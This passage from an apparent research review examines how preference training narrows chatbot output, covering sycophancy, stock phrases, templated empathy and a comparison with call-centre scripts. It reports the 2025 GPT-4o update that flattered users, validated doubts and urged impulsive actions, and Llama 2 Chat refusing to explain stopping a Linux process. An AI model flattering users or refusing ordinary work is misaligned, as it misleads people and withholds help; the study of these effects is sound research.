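If a model tells both believers in a conspiracy theory and sceptics that they are right, it expresses a wide range of opinions overall. But each user gets a narrower range of responses, because the model no longer corrects or questions them. Most of the measures above would miss this, since they pool answers and don't measure whether each one agrees with the user who receives it.

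The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* gives an example in which someone claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

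The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

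OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update. People who rate one pleasant answer at a time may not notice that the model never disagrees. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

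### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Suppose the reference model endorses a user's false belief with probability p. In the ideal trained model, this probability changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

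For example, if annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it 52.5% of the time, the reward gap is 0.1. At β = 0.1, a model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before preference training would do so 40% of the time afterwards. A model that started at 1% would stay below 3%, because p(1 − p) is tiny when p, the starting rate, is 1%. A model with reliable knowledge before preference training is therefore partly protected.

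Average rewards alone do not determine whether agreement becomes more common, because a small β gives great weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.2 below the corrections, but one in ten is charming enough to score 0.5 above them. Corrections still have the higher average reward. At β = 1, agreement falls from 20% to 18%, but at β = 0.1 it rises to 79%.

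To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

Another model then wrote several answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where agreement earned higher rewards and reduced it on the others. This supports the predicted direction, although selecting among finished answers differs from training. In a separate comparison, a model trained with RLHF agreed with false beliefs more often than its fine-tuned predecessor.

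The experiment starts from reward models, so it does not show that annotators caused the bias. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so this suspicion fits the GPT-4o episode, but it has not been tested.

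### Stock refusals and hedging

The evidence on refusals is mostly anecdotal. Lambert recalls that Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process on the grounds that harming one would be unethical. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", hedging and excessive apologies as typical of early chat models that were trained too far. Without rates, these examples cannot show how much variety the models lost.

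GRPO runs by Zhang, Milli and colleagues made models refuse nearly everything, which is some experimental support for the idea that RLHF can make models refuse too much. But Lambert blames the refusals of 2023 mainly on overly cautious developers, not on RLHF itself, and says the problem faded very fast. Researchers can now measure excessive refusal with tests such as XSTest.

### Useful narrowness and newer models

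Someone who asks how to stop a frozen program needs one command that works, not a range of answers. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when the model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. For dangerous requests, such as asking for instructions to make a weapon, developers want the default to hold even when the user tries to override it.

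A uniform style can help readers too. Lambert compared three open models before and after DPO on 16 prompts. Before DPO, the answers tended to be a single block of prose. After DPO, they kept the same facts but usually began with a definition, followed by headings and numbered lists. Lambert finds this format easier to use.

Some of the variety that models lose consists of mistakes. In Parikh's census, Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. In a hand-checked sample of 22 of these, 15 were valid, and most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* cites a finding that preference-tuned models can be more diverse than their predecessors when quality is taken into account.

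Newer models may also write more varied prose. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) finds older chat models strikingly templated compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose answers vary more in sentence length and change direction more often. This is one reader's impression.

Parikh's figures show the opposite for most companies. The census scores each model in bits by how unlikely its answers are among those of all the other models. A score of 1 means a typical probability of one half, and each extra bit halves that probability.

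| Family | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 |
| Qwen | 2.5-72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 models: 1.20 to 1.57 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00; Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |

These comparisons mix large and small models, and Parikh finds no overall trend after accounting for that. Claude models became more conformist up to the Opus 4 models, and some later ones became less so. Opus 4.6, one of the models that nostalgebraist finds more varied, scored only 1.14, among the lowest of all 105 models. These findings are compatible because a model can vary its sentences and still name an oak whenever someone asks for a tree.

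## How much of this comes from preference data rather than other training steps?

Preference data probably cause some of this narrowing, but no experiment has measured how much. A chat model is trained in several stages, each with its own data, and people who saw only the finished model have blamed the wrong stage before.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) described odd habits in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there was no one answer to this question. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older model that lacked its later training spread its choices fairly evenly. janus attributed these habits to RLHF and discussed them with dozens of people over several months, and nobody objected. Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, and the post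 now opens with a correction and an apology.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not strongly favor 97 when given the same prompt, and there was no consistent difference between the models across four prompts for random numbers. One commenter was unconvinced because they had found it far harder to get different kinds of poem from text-davinci-003 than from its predecessor. The post had measured how uncertain each model was about its next token, but the commenter pointed out that a model can have many options for each word and still end every story with a wedding party.

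The correction rules out the RLHF algorithm as the source of text-davinci-002's habits, but preference data may still have shaped them. According to the follow-up, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. janus also found a note in which OpenAI said that this model and its sibling used the same human feedback data as the RLHF version.

### Variety after each stage of training

Researchers can avoid janus's mistake by testing the same model after each stage of training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. For each of 500 posts, they had both versions generate 16 summaries.

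After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. A third measure, how often texts contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

The team also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries written by the SFT model, with no further training. Across different posts, these picks were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. The same preference data therefore reduced variety across posts under RLHF but not under this method. The comparison doesn't cover repeated summaries of a single post, where RLHF had reduced variety most.

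When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, variety among the model's outputs for a single post fell further. This conflicts with the formula for the ideal trained model, under which a stronger penalty should bring the model back towards the variety of the SFT version. Their training probably did not reach the ideal solution, so we can't use the formula alone to predict how much variety a real training run will remove.

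Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so they could not measure the diversity lost during SFT. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) started from the base model. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, and sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version.

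Olmo 3 has three lines of models. Think models reason at length before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip both SFT and DPO. The average changes in variety of meaning are given as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
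| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for about a third of the final loss of diversity. In the Think line it accounts for very little, perhaps because little diversity remained before DPO. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million answers from just two other models, while Instruct's data came from more sources.

In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model. That first round of SFT had removed most of the variety, leaving only 38% of the original. Further SFT on the broader data restored some of it, raising the figure to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%.

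Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when and how sharply diversity falls. Their evidence is suggestive, but the two training lines they compare differ in more than their data, since one starts from the point where the other finished SFT. They call for experiments that vary the data directly.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. The researchers therefore compared only correct answers on six tasks. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on one programming test less than 10% did, so most of the variety lost there was among incorrect answers.

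### Why the studies disagree

Liu (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Alignment Tax*, that SFT preserves variety and DPO removes it. Liu tested Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, at three stages of training with 200 questions about common misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times, and Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. Liu also measured each version's average uncertainty about the next token.

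| Measure | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO's share of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all ten answers fell into one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 63% |
| Average number of groups per question | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | 49% |
| Uncertainty about the next token (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 | 70% |

Liu blames DPO mainly because of the 4.0% in the first row, but that is only eight of 200 questions, and SFT had already produced three of them. SFT and DPO reduced the average number of groups equally.

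Tülu 3, a second family of models, gave a different result. Its average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and a round of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Liu concludes that the loss of diversity depends on the training recipe. The most extreme figures come from Qwen3-14B. The base model's ten answers all fell into one group for 1% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the chat model. No intermediate version is public, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from SFT and how much from preference training.

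Liu's results conflict with those of Karouzos and colleagues partly because the two studies measure different things. Liu's study groups answers by spelling. In the Olmo models, variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. On a story-writing task, the Think line's score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure based on spelling could therefore miss much of the diversity that SFT removes. Liu's own checks on a larger set of 790 questions also suggest this, since the Qwen chat model's answers fell into a single group 40% of the time when the software compared spelling and 79% of the time when it compared meaning.

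The share of questions with a single group also depended on length, falling from 32% to 8% when Liu let the Qwen chat model write up to 200 tokens instead of 40. The drop may partly be an artefact, since longer texts have more room to differ in spelling.

In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) distinguished the variety in a model's next-token predictions from the variety in its finished text. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Even for one model, the stage that causes the collapse may therefore depend on which kind of variety is measured.

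### Preference data can enter through other stages

Even with better measures, stage-by-stage comparisons can also misattribute the loss of diversity, because developers often take SFT examples from models that have already had preference training. OpenAI's goblins reached its fine-tuning data this way. If a new model learns to imitate a preference-trained model's narrow answers, the loss will appear at the SFT stage, although preference data may have caused it.

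Kirk and colleagues also compared SFT and RLHF models that follow general instructions, and saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. The SFT model's training data may also help explain the result, because it included answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The SFT model therefore learned partly by imitating a preference-trained model.

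A loss of diversity during DPO may have nothing to do with human annotators. GPT-4 judged the comparisons used for Zephyr, GPT-4o judged the new ones for Tülu 3, and Olmo's Instruct data include pairs judged by a GPT model. Of these stage-by-stage studies, only the one by Kirk and colleagues clearly relies on human comparisons. The others show how preference training can affect diversity, but they provide almost no evidence about the effects of tired, hurried or unrepresentative annotators.

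### Supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's answers

SFT has no built-in tendency to make a model narrower. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people by the chance that two answers to the same question match. If 60% of people choose coffee and 40% choose tea, two people's answers will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a model picks coffee 90% of the time, two of its answers will match 82% of the time, so it is too narrow, while a model that splits its choices evenly will give matching answers 50% of the time, so it is slightly too varied.

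The gap between these two chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap can't exceed 10 percentage points. SFT reduces this divergence when its examples come from the people the model is supposed to resemble, so with enough examples the model's variety has to approach theirs.

The team then fine-tuned its four small chat models on people's survey answers and, separately, on programs that people had written. On the programming problems, the models' typical match rates were initially between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human rate, and training raised the low rates and lowered the high ones towards the human rate. On the surveys, all four models ended up close to the human rate.

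These results fit what happened to Olmo. Imitating two similar teachers produced a narrow model, and imitating a broader set of sources restored some variety. The results don't show which training stage had made three of the four chat models too narrow on the surveys. They also concern questions for which the researchers had many human answers, which developers rarely have for ordinary chat requests.

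### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace the source of one narrow habit, models' reuse of the same few words in stories. They gave four models five simple prompts for a story, running each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including Elias, Elara, keeper and lighthouse. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

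The researchers could examine the training data of only one of the four models, an Olmo 3 model. Its post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and 3,053 of them (about 4%) included at least one of the 11 words.

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

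The words are most concentrated in the later stages, which is why Hamilton and Mimno suspect that small datasets combined with powerful training methods are responsible. But more than two-thirds of the examples are in the SFT data, so SFT could also be responsible.

Hamilton and Mimno say that the words' frequency in the data cannot explain their dominance in the output, and they did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the work when they describe it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories. If so, models might default to Elias because they avoid anything risky.

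The researchers found that 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data mention lighthouses, but they didn't check the rejected ones. DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, so that figure means little without the rate among rejected stories. If those mention lighthouses just as often, the preferences themselves give the model no clear reason to write about them more. The data are public, so anyone could check this with a simple count.

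### The chat template as a rival cause

The format of a request can change how varied a trained model's responses are. Yun and colleagues gave five chat models the same requests both in the usual chat template and as plain text. The plain text version produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for random news 1,024 times, the template produced almost only science stories, while plain text also produced stories about sport, health and politics.

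One of the five models, Tülu 3 after SFT, had received no preference training. On a story-completion test it scored 0.39 for variety with the template and 0.56 without it, so the template can reduce variety even without preference training. The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model with and without the template in its training examples, again without preference training. The version trained and tested on plain instructions gave more varied outputs on eight of nine tasks.

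Removing the template only at inference hurts performance. The small Llama model trained with the template solved 39% of grade-school math problems with it and 24% without it.

A chat template's markers have no meaning to a model before training, so they may trigger habits that the model learned elsewhere, including from preference data, rather than being a separate cause of lost diversity. Either way, they can distort comparisons between training stages. A researcher who gives the base model plain text and the chat model a template has changed both the training and the format, and may attribute an effect of the format to the training.

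### What would settle the question

To isolate the effect of preference data, researchers would have to train several copies of one SFT model with the same prompts, algorithm, β, template and number of comparisons. The copies would differ only in who judged the answers, which answers the judges saw, or the conditions in which they worked. Existing experiments cover parts of this design.

| What differs between the copies | Closest existing experiment | What it leaves open |
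|---|---|---|
| The annotators | Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose choices they had left out of training | Whether models trained on different people's choices differ in variety |
| The candidate answers | Zhang, Milli and colleagues changed the candidates while an AI judge applied a fixed value | Whether human choices have the same effect, and what happens to overall variety |
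| The amount of disagreement | Dierking and colleagues reversed some of the preferences at random | Whether real disagreement has the same effect |
| The working conditions | None | Everything |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues come closest to the full design, because they kept the judge and the training method fixed and still found large differences in what the model learned. But they measured whether the model learned a particular value, and a model can learn a value well and still give everyone the same answer.

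Dierking and colleagues changed the labels instead. In some of their RLHF runs, they reversed the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. Even at 45%, which left a majority of only 55 to 45, training still moved the model's default towards the majority side, and this held across their set-ups. But random reversals imitate real disagreement only crudely, because annotators disagree more on some subjects than on others, and the same people tend to side with each other.

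A full experiment would also need a copy of the model trained on preferences chosen by coin flip. With enough comparisons, a reward model trained on coin flips should rate all answers about equally, so training against it should ideally leave the SFT model unchanged. If that copy still became less diverse, the training process would be responsible, and researchers could subtract its loss of diversity from the losses in the other copies. They could also train another copy with SFT on the preferred answers alone, which would show how much of the loss depends on the preferences and how much on the method that uses them.

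One copy per condition would not be enough, because training enlarges chance differences between groups of annotators. Suppose people are evenly split between coffee and tea, and two groups each make 1,000 independent choices. One group could easily pick coffee 51.5% of the time and the other 48.5%. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that suggests each drink equally often, the first group's model would suggest coffee 65% of the time and the second group's 35%. Researchers who saw just these two models might conclude that the groups had different tastes.

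Researchers could first test the annotators' role using existing judgements. Community Alignment includes many prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers could train one model on the choices of people with similar tastes and another on the choices of a group of the same size with mixed tastes who judged the same answers. Testing the effect of working conditions would require new data. For example, researchers could collect choices made under short and long time limits and train a separate model on each set. No one seems to have published either experiment.

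## How far does the comparison with overloaded customer-service work hold?

The idea that strain on annotators makes chatbots formulaic rests partly on a comparison with customer service, because there are no experiments on annotators' working conditions. The argument is that staff at an overloaded service desk fall back on a few safe, polite replies that pass inspection but fit few callers, and that a model trained on narrow or hurried judgements may do the same.

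The comparison's claim that chatbots sound like service staff has much better support than its claim that overload is the reason in both cases.

### Where the comparison comes from

In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist called ChatGPT a "managerial fantasy of 'ideal' customer service", but still preferred it to Claude 2, which seemed more like an annoying coworker. Nostalgebraist complained that developers could have tuned a language model to imitate almost any character and had chosen these.

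The essayist Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation for the odd habits that janus had found in text-davinci-002. A base model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it has to infer from each prompt who is writing. Developers then merge all the annotators' ratings into one score, as if a single person had given them. A model trained on that score no longer has to infer the speaker, who is always the same obedient, equivocating clerk. Branwen thought the clerk was an unintended result of carelessness in assembling the data.

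janus's correction applies here too, since Branwen assumed that OpenAI had used RLHF. The account also leaves something out. Branwen expected a model that always speaks as one clerk to remain able to make random choices, since a clerk can toss a coin. But models such as GPT-4o do badly even at picking random numbers.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the same idea more fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. They use this to explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, since someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

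If rewarding some of a character's traits also teaches a model the others, annotators who reward apologies and reassurance could push it towards the character of a service representative, including habits that nobody rewarded. That would help explain why a customer-service tone turns up in conversations that have nothing to do with service. This is an extrapolation, though. It also explains a consistent character better than it explains stock phrases, since a good shop assistant can keep the same character while saying something different to each customer.

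Ordinary users make the comparison too. In *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one person complained of forced phrases such as "I understand why you think that way" and likened the result to a poor attempt at customer service. This user blamed safety rules, and neither nostalgebraist nor Branwen blamed tired annotators, so the overload part of the comparison does not come from these critics.

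### What call-centre research measures

*Turnover intentions in a call center* describes call-centre work as a sort of advanced Taylorism, after the engineer Frederick Taylor, who divided factory work into simple, timed steps. According to *Can music with prosocial lyrics heal the working world?*, two common measures of performance are the number of calls an agent takes and their average length, so agents who take many short calls are rated well. Neither measure depends on what the agent says. Not all call centres work this way, and *Inbound Call Centers and Emotional Dissonance in the Job Demands* reports a recent shift towards letting staff make more decisions.

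Agents also have to manage their feelings, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called emotional labour in 1983. *AI on My Shoulder* (Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In surface acting, an agent changes only the emotion the customer sees, and in deep acting, the agent tries to see the situation differently. Employers train service staff in surface acting, which can lower their job satisfaction. Agents often have little freedom to decide how to respond to a rude customer, and regular rudeness puts them at risk of burnout.

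Contact with customers does not seem harmful in itself. *The Role of Job Demands–Resources (JDR) between Service Workers' Emotional Labor* cites a study of 198 call-centre employees in which burnout increased with how often customers were aggressive and how stressful the employees found the aggression.

Burnout combines exhaustion, detachment from other people and a sense of achieving little. A detached agent might well read from the script, but *Dysfunctional Customer Behavior, Employee Service Sabotage, and Sustainability* treats exhaustion as a basic cause of disruptive behaviour by staff towards customers. Some exhausted agents may therefore keep to the polite script while others abandon it. Research on customer-service burnout mostly measures exhaustion, job satisfaction and performance, and offers little evidence about how varied agents' replies are, so the human side of the comparison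 is less certain than it sounds.

### What scripts do to replies

Some companies now give agents an AI tool that suggests what to say, like a script but more flexible. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, summarises a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which such a tool helped agents solve more customers' problems and left customers more satisfied. It also led less skilled agents to communicate more like highly skilled ones, so the differences between agents probably shrank while the service improved.

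Agents may welcome AI suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba. Of 191 low-performing agents who answered a survey, 77% agreed that the suggestions made them faster, and 64% thought the suggestions were good. Low performers have the most to gain from suggestions, so stronger agents might be less enthusiastic.

These results show that less variety between agents can be good for customers if the advice that disappears is mostly bad. They don't show that fixed scripts work well, because the tools adapt their suggestions to the conversation. A fixed script is likely to do the most harm when a caller has a problem that its author did not foresee.

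### A template for sympathy

Chatbots seem to follow something like a script when people ask for emotional support. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models replied to Reddit posts seeking support. They labelled the phrases in each reply using a set of ten tactics, such as validating feelings, paraphrasing and giving advice, then looked for a sequence of tactics that fit as many replies as possible.

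The template begins by restating the person's problem and telling them that their feelings make sense. It then gives advice or information and alternates between reassurance and more advice until the end. In one case, a poster's rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The model wrote that it was sorry to hear this, called the poster's passion for the game understandable, listed six numbered tips, and closed with a reminder that well-being matters more than any game.

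| | Model replies that fit the template | Human replies that fit the template |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 101 posts | 83% to 90% | 40% (paid writers with a background in psychology) |
| Second study, 1,000 posts | 60% to 83% | 6% (the top-rated Reddit comments) |

The second study is the fairer test because the researchers built the template on replies from the first. Even so, a template designed around human replies might have revealed more regularity in those replies. The template also describes the order of the tactics, so two replies can fit it without sharing a sentence.

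The paid writers' replies fitted the template more than six times as often as the Reddit commenters' replies did. Perhaps people paid to comfort strangers drift towards the same routine, which would support the comparison with service work. But the two groups answered different sets of posts, and 68% of the Reddit commenters described their own experiences, compared with 17% of the paid writers.

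The models never described such experiences. In the first study, they also asked questions in only 1% to 11% of their replies. A helper who asks no questions has to guess what the person needs, which is also the main weakness of a script.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, supports the same conclusion. It tracked 15 support strategies and found that models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used the strategies more evenly. The standard deviation of the strategies' rates of use was 16.3 for people and 20.8 to 22.9 for the model families, where a higher figure means less even use.

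Readers nevertheless liked the models' replies. In the first of the two Reddit studies, raters gave them average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for the human replies. Service staff can also prefer a model's messages. Das Swain and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4o to support representatives dealing with rude clients, and 143 representatives judged its messages more sincere and useful than messages written by people in the same job.

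If annotators share these tastes, preference training will reward the template even when the annotators are rested and careful. But Gueorguieva and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results cannot show how much of the template comes from preference data.

### "I will catch you steadily"

In 2026, Chinese users of ChatGPT turned one such comforting phrase into a joke. The model kept telling them 我会稳稳地接住你, literally "I will catch you steadily", to signal that it was willing to talk about their feelings. Some users drew ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting to break someone's fall. Zeyi Yang reported the story in Wired, and Wilkins summarises it in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*.

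Wired suggested typicality bias, annotators' preference for familiar text, as an explanation. Max Spero, who runs the AI-writing detection company Pangram, added that developers can reward a piece of good writing but don't know how to express that it stops being good after ten repetitions.

For example, suppose that a supportive reply with the phrase beats the same reply without it in 55% of comparisons, and that the reference model uses the phrase in 5% of such replies. With β at 0.1, the ideal trained model uses it in 28% of them. Every annotator may have judged their own comparison correctly. The harm comes from seeing the phrase repeatedly, which happens to users but not to an annotator comparing two replies to one prompt.

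These numbers are invented, and the real cause of the phrase is unknown. Spero does not work for OpenAI, and the phrase could have come from the text the model first learned from, or from a misjudged reward, as the goblins did. Typicality bias explains another of ChatGPT's Chinese habits less well, that of telling users 砍一刀 (roughly "help me slash the price"), a slogan from the shopping platform Pinduoduo. The slogan is familiar, but few annotators are likely to have chosen an answer because it contained an irritating advertisement.

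### Matching the parts

| Service desk | Preference training | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Workload: long queues and targets for short calls | Annotators' time limits and daily quotas | The workload falls on the people who judge the replies, while a model writes them |
| Scorecard: a reviewer's marks for a call | The reward model's score for an answer | The reward model infers what to reward from people's choices |
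| Script: lines that the company has written | Phrases that training has made more common | Usually nobody wrote the phrases for that purpose |
| Escalation: passing a difficult caller to a supervisor | Advising the user to see a professional | Nobody takes over the conversation |

Of these four, the scorecard matches best. A reviewer who marks one call at a time can check that the agent apologised, but will not notice that the agent apologises to everyone in the same words. Preference data have the same limitation, and the resemblance is even closer when developers score answers with rubrics.

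The comparison with a customer-service script holds less well, because a company chooses a script's wording and can delete a line overnight, whereas OpenAI had to search for the source of ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. Some of the general tone may still be deliberate. A company that sells one assistant to schools, banks and lonely people has good reason to want it polite and inoffensive, and can ask for this in its annotators' guidelines. Where this is the reason for the service tone, neither strain nor accident is needed to explain it.

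The comparison fails almost completely on escalation. Das Swain and colleagues note that many clients still prefer a human representative for complicated complaints and emotional support. Clients of a service desk may eventually reach one, but the poster with the video game received a list with "Professional Help" as its sixth item.

### The strain is on the inspectors

The largest flaw in the comparison is that the model talking to users does not get tired, as a call-centre worker talking to customers does. Any exhausted people in preference training are the ones judging the replies. The model's parameters normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so it is no more likely to use a stock phrase in its millionth conversation than in its first.

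Models can show something like strain within a conversation. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. But stock phrases often appear in the first reply, before anything has gone wrong.

Overworked quality inspectors at a call centre are a better counterpart for the annotators. An inspector with two minutes per call might check for the greeting, the apology and the offer of further help, because those are easy to hear, and not check whether the advice was right. Agents who wanted good marks would learn to say those lines, even if they were not overworked themselves. Similarly, hurried annotators might reward whatever is quickest to recognise. This version of the comparison is at least consistent with how preference training works, but it is just as untested.

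### Would strained judges reward a script?

The comparison with customer-service work predicts that strain on annotators will lead to more formulaic responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who offer the one detailed hypothesis about strained annotators, expect the opposite, at least in conversations with distressed users, where they think strain will produce warm engagement instead of formulaic refusals.

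Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that customer support and therapeutic dialogue can both sound warm while differing in structure, so software that only scores positive language would not tell them apart. For comparison, they describe a model that developers have simply made more agreeable, which they expect to validate the user's feelings and then move on to practical matters in a balanced way.

The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found looks more like that agreeable model, because it validates first but soon moves on to advice or information. One comparison gives a hint of support for the strain hypothesis, which roughly predicts comfort with less advice. GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96% of its replies in the first study, while the newer GPT-4o did so in only 55% in the second, and both validated feelings in at least 90%. But the second study used different posts and had an AI model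 label the tactics instead of people, so the drop may have nothing to do with how the models were trained.

The service-desk comparison therefore explains how a reply can pass every inspection and still become tiresome with repetition, since inspectors see one reply at a time. It only illustrates the possibility that overload contributes. Shorter shifts and better pay would be good for annotators, but if they still judged replies one at a time, they could still teach a model to tell everyone that it will "catch them steadily".

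## What keeps preference data and model behaviour varied?

Developers can protect variety when they collect judgements, build reward models, choose training pairs and fine-tune. The last two stages have produced the largest measured gains, mostly in tests on creative writing. Changes to annotation practice help developers work out what a disagreement between annotators means, but researchers have rarely measured their effects on the finished model.

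### Asking the same person twice

A 60 to 40 vote for coffee may come from people who are undecided, people in two settled camps, or a group in which most people don't care and pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these cases. Developers can separate them by asking some people the same question again and letting people say they have no preference.

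| What lies behind the 60 to 40 vote | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier choice | People who would say they have no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks coffee six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick coffee and 40% always pick tea | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick coffee and 80% don't care | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A developer can average the votes of undecided people, but should let the model adapt to the user when people are split into two camps. If most people have no preference, the developer can learn little from the vote about what they want.

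The method needs many judgements per question, but many real datasets have one vote per prompt. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary votes on each question and up to 64 repeated ones. They also assume that people answer afresh the second time. Someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it will look more decided than they are.

People can change their choices when they judge the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 74% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, and some of the changed verdicts may have been ties rather than reversals. The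 researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which makes the data more reliable but discards mild preferences.

Repeats can also show whether an annotator is being careful. Companies usually have an expert check a sample of the work, but this is a poor test when tastes differ. If opinion on every pair splits 60 to 40, a careful annotator will agree with a careful expert 52% of the time, and an annotator who answers a fifth of the questions at random will agree 51.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of four public datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 judgements to tell careful annotators from careless ones with reasonable confidence.

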